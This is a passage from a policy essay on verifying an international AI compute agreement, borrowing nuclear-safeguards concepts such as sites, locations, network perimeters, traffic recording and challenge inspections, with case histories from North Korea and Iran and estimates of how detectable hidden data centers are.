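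A company could also divide control on purpose by putting two neighbouring halls under separate subsidiaries, each with its own staff. The IAEA tells nuclear states to ignore ownership for this reason. Drafters could reduce the problem by treating companies under common ownership as one operator, and by counting any customer with exclusive use of a hall as an operator too. These rules would still miss a state that secretly controls both companies, and the word "local" excludes distant campuses whoever controls them. The plant site is therefore a good model for a campus or a city, but not for campuses as far apart as those in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

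### A boundary in the network

Instead of drawing a line around land, inspectors could draw one around the cables. Harack and colleagues call this a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross without the inspectors noticing. They describe four ways to make one:

- An air gap, with no connection to the outside. Staff carry encrypted files in and out.
- Monitoring of all network traffic by special hardware at the edge of the data center, and possibly around racks or groups of racks inside it.
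- Forced encryption of everything that leaves, with one key from the operator and one from the inspectors, so neither can read the data without the other.
- Monitoring and forced encryption together.

All four assume that inspectors have checked the equipment inside and that somebody controls who goes in and out, so the digital perimeter still needs a physical boundary. It replaces the question of which buildings belong to the same site with whether each building's connections are monitored.

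This is why the island approach is attractive for distant campuses. Each building or campus would have its own perimeter, and everything beyond it would count as outside, including the company's other data centers. Cankaya and colleagues draw the perimeter this way for their traffic-recording device. If two islands trained a model together, every update they exchanged would cross both perimeters and leave a record at each. Inspectors could compare the records, as a nuclear agency compares the shipper's and receiver's figures. The hashes of the traffic should match exactly, without the measurement error that complicates nuclear accounts. Data that left one island but never reached its declared partner must have gone somewhere else.

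The costs look manageable. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) estimates that devices on the links between an AI data center and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data center. Storing the traffic would cost more. The two sites in the earlier example would send about 2.9 petabytes a day in each direction, or about 1,050 petabytes over a year of continuous training. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that hard drives for 1,260 petabytes would cost around €22.5 million, or under 1% of the cost of a data center with 100,000 GPUs. Since both sites would hold the same data, one copy of each direction's traffic might be enough.

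Understanding the traffic is harder than recording it. Harack and colleagues warn that inspectors who examined everything crossing the perimeter would still not know its full meaning, and that an operator could hide messages in digits that look like noise. The updates in a training run consist almost entirely of such digits. An operator who hid a message in the last bit of every 16-bit number could send almost 17 Gbit/s of secret data over the 267 Gbit/s link. Inspectors could find this by rerunning a sample of training steps, but only if the rerun gave exactly the same numbers, and nobody has shown that this would work for a large run across several sites.

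An ordinary link that carries only answers to customers leaves much less room for cheating. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could hide about 40 megabits a second in its text output. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model could be smuggled out in under three days, but training with a secret partner in the usual way would be too slow, because one exchange of 2 terabytes would take more than four days. So the perimeter is much better at preventing joint training than theft of a finished model, which suits the purpose of defining a cluster.

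### Making the islands real

Besides monitoring the links, an agreement could make them too slow for joint training. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text but not training updates.

Limiting the bandwidth out of each group of chips looks promising. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a second, and each token takes three bytes, a group of 128 chips needs about 6 megabits a second to send out its tokens. At that speed, sending a single 2-terabyte training update would take about a month. The operator could shrink the update, merge updates less often or train a smaller model, so a limit would have to take all three into account. Even so, thousands of such groups probably could not train a large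 model together without an enormous loss of speed.

This would also stop honest developers from training across several groups, so an agreement that permits some large runs could not apply it everywhere. Operators also have to load new models onto the chips, which would take a month at the same speed, and images and video take more data than text. Inspectors could lift the limit on incoming data while somebody watched, or allow the fast links only in data centers approved for training. Operators of data centers that only run models for customers would have less reason to object.

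Cankaya suggests that an island could be as small as a few hundred chips for inference, but might have to be as large as the whole cluster for training, unless inspectors found a way to sample the very heavy traffic inside. In that design, the agency and the operator would negotiate the size. The operator would probably argue for large islands, because fewer devices would then interfere with its work. But a large island leaves more room to hide a job, and inspectors would have to rely on compute accounting to find it.

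At the small end, Harack and colleagues describe data centers in shipping containers, mainly for armed forces that want to hide where their computers are. Inspectors would check a container once and seal it, and the operator could then move it anywhere while its sensors kept reporting. Harack and colleagues consider this speculative, partly because repairs would mean bringing the container back and because sound or radio signals in the sensor data might reveal its location. It is still the clearest case of a computing facility that the nuclear definition of a site could not describe, since the container has a boundary but no fixed location that a state could mark on a map.

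### Combining the repairs

A perimeter with permanent monitoring would stop an operator from evading a connection test by unplugging cables before a visit, because the monitoring devices keep recording when the inspectors are away. It could still miss an undeclared cable or transmitter. Harack and colleagues note that the operator would have to show that no other equipment in the building could send signals out, and that smaller devices make this harder to prove. The search would have to cover the network rooms, cable ducts and roof, all of which a site declaration would list.

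This is a good reason to keep the site and add the other tools to it. Inspectors would use the land boundary to find buildings, power supplies and unexpected cables. The plant site's test of common control would determine which neighbouring buildings belong inside the boundary, and a short list of shared services would replace the vague term "essential services". The state would list the high-capacity links to other sites, and devices on those links would check whether the list was accurate. Epoch AI's database covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, so an agency could reach a large part of the chips by starting with fairly few sites.

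The rules could differ from link to link. A campus that had declared no joint training could have a low limit on outgoing data, with an automatic alarm if traffic exceeded it. Two campuses with permission to train together could have a fast link between them, full records at both ends and a shared computing account. If a third party connected to one of the huts along the route and only listened, the records at both ends would still agree and would show nothing unusual. Mandatory encryption would make the intercepted data useless to anyone without the keys, but the operator might have given the third party the keys. Inspectors would therefore also need to know the cable's route and have the right to visit the huts.

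## How would an agreement reach places nobody declared?

A nuclear site covers only the surroundings of a plant or laboratory that the state has declared. For everywhere else, safeguards law uses the word "location", which neither the 1972 model agreement nor the Additional Protocol defines. A location needs no fence, no minimum amount of uranium and no link to a known plant, so it could be a warehouse, a field or an army base. But the IAEA needs a reason before it can name a location, and its inspectors are allowed to do much less there than on a site.

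### Samples before a look around

Article 5.c of the Protocol (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) requires a state to let inspectors take environmental samples at any location the agency specifies. The samples can be air, water, plants, soil or smears taken by wiping a surface with a cloth. Laboratories then search them for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. A uranium particle whose enrichment clearly differs from that of natural uranium must have come from somebody's nuclear work.

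The agency may use this power only to resolve a question about the state's declarations or an inconsistency in them. It must give the usual day's notice. It must also let the state explain before it asks for access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.

When inspectors first arrive at an undeclared location, they may only take samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the results don't resolve the question, which usually means a second visit because laboratory analysis takes weeks. At a declared centrifuge workshop, they can look around immediately and read production and shipping records. Sampling first suits governments that worry about industrial espionage, because a cloth wiped along a window ledge reveals little about how a factory works.

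As with a private workshop near a site, a state that is "unable" to give access must try to satisfy the agency in another way, which here can mean offering adjacent locations. If a court refused to open a private house, for example, inspectors might sample the street outside. This is a reasonable substitute when inspectors are looking for nuclear work, because particles leave the building on shoes, in drains and through ventilation.

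Article 9 provides for wide-area sampling, in which inspectors collect samples at a set of places to check a whole region for undeclared nuclear work. The agency may not ask for this until its Board has approved the method and the procedures.

Some governments have added protections in their own law. The United States, a nuclear-weapon state, accepted the Protocol voluntarily and kept a right to exclude activities for reasons of national security. A section of the US Code, *Application of national security exclusion to location-specific environmental sampling* (2013), requires the government to refuse all location-specific environmental sampling in the country unless the President makes a formal determination. An AI agreement would need the same government to cooperate, since most of the largest AI data centers are on its territory.

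### The older power

The 1972 agreement already let the agency go beyond its routine inspections. If the agency considers the information from a state inadequate for its work, it can seek a special inspection, with access to additional information or locations. The two sides must consult at once, but the agency can enter additional locations only "in agreement with the State". If they disagree, the state can take the question to the Board, and either side can go to arbitration. In urgent cases the Board can call on the state to act before the dispute is settled.

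| | Asking about a place | Sampling at a location | Special inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Both agreements | Article 5.c of the Protocol | Paragraphs 73 and 77 of the 1972 agreement |
| Reason needed | The agency wants a report or declaration clarified | A question or inconsistency | The state's information is inadequate |
| What the agency gets | An explanation | Samples, then a look around if they settle nothing | Records, measurements and access to additional places |
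| If the state resists | The agency can ask for access | The state must offer nearby places or other means | The Board can demand access |

The Board can demand access to a site and still not get it, as happened when North Korea refused to open two suspected waste stores at Yongbyon. The agency asked for a special inspection of both in February 1993, and on 25 February the Board gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the Board reported the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but a 1994 agreement with the United States postponed access to the two structures, and inspectors never entered them.

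The IAEA had a strong case, since its own samples contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium and American satellite images also cast doubt on that account. But it could not force North Korea to give inspectors access. Its booklet on strengthened safeguards cites the events in North Korea and Iraq's secret programme as reasons why inspectors must also look for undeclared work.

### Four places in Iran

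The hardest test of Article 5.c has been in Iran, which never ratified the Protocol but applied it provisionally for several years. The earliest of the four cases was Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the IAEA asked for access because of published satellite images, and its inspectors visited in June 2004. By then Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly that they could learn very little from sampling.

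The agency began a second investigation in 2018. That September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. In 2019 the agency sent Iran questions about possible undeclared material and activities and explained in detail why it was asking. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad that year and at Varamin and Marivan in 2020, after Iran had refused access to the latter two for about seven months. The IAEA (2025) reports that inspectors found man-made uranium particles at all three places.

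Iran's explanations did not satisfy the agency. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* lists only Turquzabad and Varamin as unexplained, but in June 2025 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, also named Marivan and linked all three sites to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s (UN News, 2025). The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found undeclared material or activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. For Lavisan-Shian, the agency reached its conclusion without particles and relied on other evidence.

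Iran rejects all of this. In comments published by IRNA (2024), the state news agency, the government said it had never had any such location to declare and that the IAEA's claims lacked authentic documents. Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, its reply to the 2025 assessment, denies there is credible evidence of any proliferation risk. The complaint about documents has some force when the information comes from a hostile government, but it is much weaker against particles that the IAEA's own inspectors collected.

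On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement over the undeclared locations. Israel attacked the next day. The IAEA wrote in June 2026 that it had been unable to visit any place under the Protocol since February 2021, when Iran stopped applying it. Since the attacks, the agency has relied heavily on commercial satellite images. In February 2026 it told Iran that the images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 60%, and asked to verify the material there, but Iran did not let it in.

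An open-ended right to name a location does not help inspectors who do not know which place to name. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling". The IAEA still did not know exactly where Iran's newest declared enrichment plant was, according to Reuters.

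### What could point to a hidden data center

In each of these cases, the agency could back its request with a photograph, a mismatch between samples and records, or information that another government had probably supplied. Computing leaves no particles to sample, so an AI agency would need other kinds of evidence.

Electricity is the most obvious source of evidence about undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants with comparable needs. They think it unlikely that any large data center today gets its power through buried lines. But a determined government might be able to avoid the grid by powering a hidden cluster with its own reactor. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers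 produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

Infrared cameras can also detect the heat leaving the building. Construction offers another chance of detection, since it takes months and requires lorries and cranes. Sales records can show who bought the chips and where the seller sent them, and Baker and colleagues suggest also asking the suppliers of the many other specialised parts in a data center. Insiders may be the best source. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews with researchers, as feasible within a year.

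Unlike a uranium particle, evidence from each of these sources has an innocent explanation that is at least as likely as a forbidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. Mining machines run day and night and need cooling, as AI chips do, so from a distance an agency could mistake a legal mine for a secret data center. It would usually need two or three kinds of evidence that agreed to build a case as strong as the one against North Korea.

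### The smallest cluster that outsiders can find

In its notes on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI expects outsiders to find large clusters easily because of the buildings' footprint, their power draw and the amount of public reporting on them. The notes do not describe a test of this.

Koopmanschap and Barten's newer analysis, from July 2026, does rest on a small test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built software to recognise data centers in satellite images, and it found every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, so the result supports MIRI's view that clusters of that size are probably relatively easy to find.

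| H100-equivalents | MIRI's notes | Koopmanschap and Barten, no deliberate hiding | Koopmanschap and Barten, deliberate hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | Satellites find it reliably | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | Likely relatively easy | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Much harder, because the cooling looks ordinary | Harder still |
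| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive outside | Harder still |

The limit comes from the cooling equipment. Cooling towers and large water chillers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A building for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a cooling tower on a building that small looks odd, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one. An operator with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket.

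Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten use an earlier estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is few enough to check one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the demand of about 100 H100s, but millions of ordinary businesses also use that much power.

Neither source justifies much confidence about a government that is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could probably account for most of the chips that Epoch AI has not traced to a company, which would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the bound is very high. Intelligence agencies, however, presumably see more than researchers using public images do.

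An agreement that relied on detecting megawatts would also let a hidden cluster have more computing power every year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt building could hold about ten times as much computing power as it does now, and satellites would be no better at finding it.

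How much small hidden clusters matter depends on the training limit. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish a run that MIRI's draft bans in 12 days. The same cluster would need more than three years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations, and even 10,000 H100s would need about four months. An agreement that banned only the largest runs could therefore rely on satellites to find most violators, but MIRI's much stricter one would have to depend on sales records and informants.

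### Hiding under the sea

A cluster on the seabed is an extreme case of an undeclared site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a model there on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Power and cooling would be manageable, and the heat from a running cluster would probably not show on the surface except in shallow, calm water. Sensors would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to pick up the hum of its electrical transformers. That is usually inside the state's territorial waters, where ships and wind farms make the same sound.

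Repairs are the bigger obstacle. Meta's training run on 16,384 H100s had an interruption about every three hours, and technicians cannot easily replace a cable on the seabed. Frequent servicing would also bring ships back to the same spot. Perhaps 20 to 30 vessels in the world could lay the power cable, and satellites can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that it would be much easier for a state to hide chips underground or in an ordinary industrial building.

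The timing argument also applies on land. A hidden cluster is easiest to find during construction or repair, and construction takes much longer than a training run. An AI agency should therefore be able to name an unfinished building as a location before any chips arrive. Modified Code 3.1 similarly gives nuclear inspectors early notice of new facilities.

### An empty hall

"Location" is the easiest nuclear place term to copy into a compute agreement. It would cover a rented basement, a shipping container, a cable hut or a pod on the seabed without redrafting, and nobody would have to decide how many chips make a facility or where a site ends. Wide searches would also be simpler than in nuclear law, because satellites can scan a whole country for cooling towers without anybody's permission, while wide-area environmental sampling needs the Board's approval and the state's cooperation.

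The Protocol's sampling rules transfer badly to AI compute, because an inspector cannot learn anything about computing by wiping a wall. The nearest equivalent would be to measure the electricity entering the building, but a meter reading cannot distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI cluster. An inspector who looks inside usually can within minutes, because racks of AI servers are easy to recognise. An AI agreement should therefore reverse the Protocol's order and let inspectors look first, with covers over any screens or documents that the owner wants to protect. For the same reason, access to a neighbouring building would be a poor substitute. If a state could not give access to the building itself, it would have to offer a better substitute, such as live video of the racks with an inspector choosing where the camera goes.

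Time is a much more serious problem. Inspectors at Turquzabad found particles from a programme that had ended in the early 2000s, even though the shipping containers that had stood there were gone. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers that weigh about 16 tonnes, a single lorryload. Once the lorry has left, inspectors will find an empty hall with a large power supply and good air conditioning. That would be suspicious, but it is not a violation, and no laboratory could determine what the machines had computed. Twenty-four hours' notice gives the owner time to load the lorry. A delay of seven months, which Iran gained in 2020, would be long enough to finish the run 17 times.

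The best existing model for reaching undeclared places is the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. No later than 12 hours after the inspectors reach the country, the host state must start recording every vehicle that leaves the place. That rule would work well for chips, though satellites would have to watch the road until it took effect. However, no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force in 1997, probably because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and may face a request in return. An AI agreement might have the same problem.

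A request from the agency itself would carry less of that risk. MIRI's draft combines challenge inspections with intelligence gathering and whistleblower protection, so an informant's tip could lead directly to a visit. The draft could also list in advance the evidence that would justify a visit, such as an unexplained load above 10 megawatts or a delivery of more than 16 H100s to an undeclared address. A state could still dispute the facts, as Iran does, but it could not also dispute whether such facts justified a visit.
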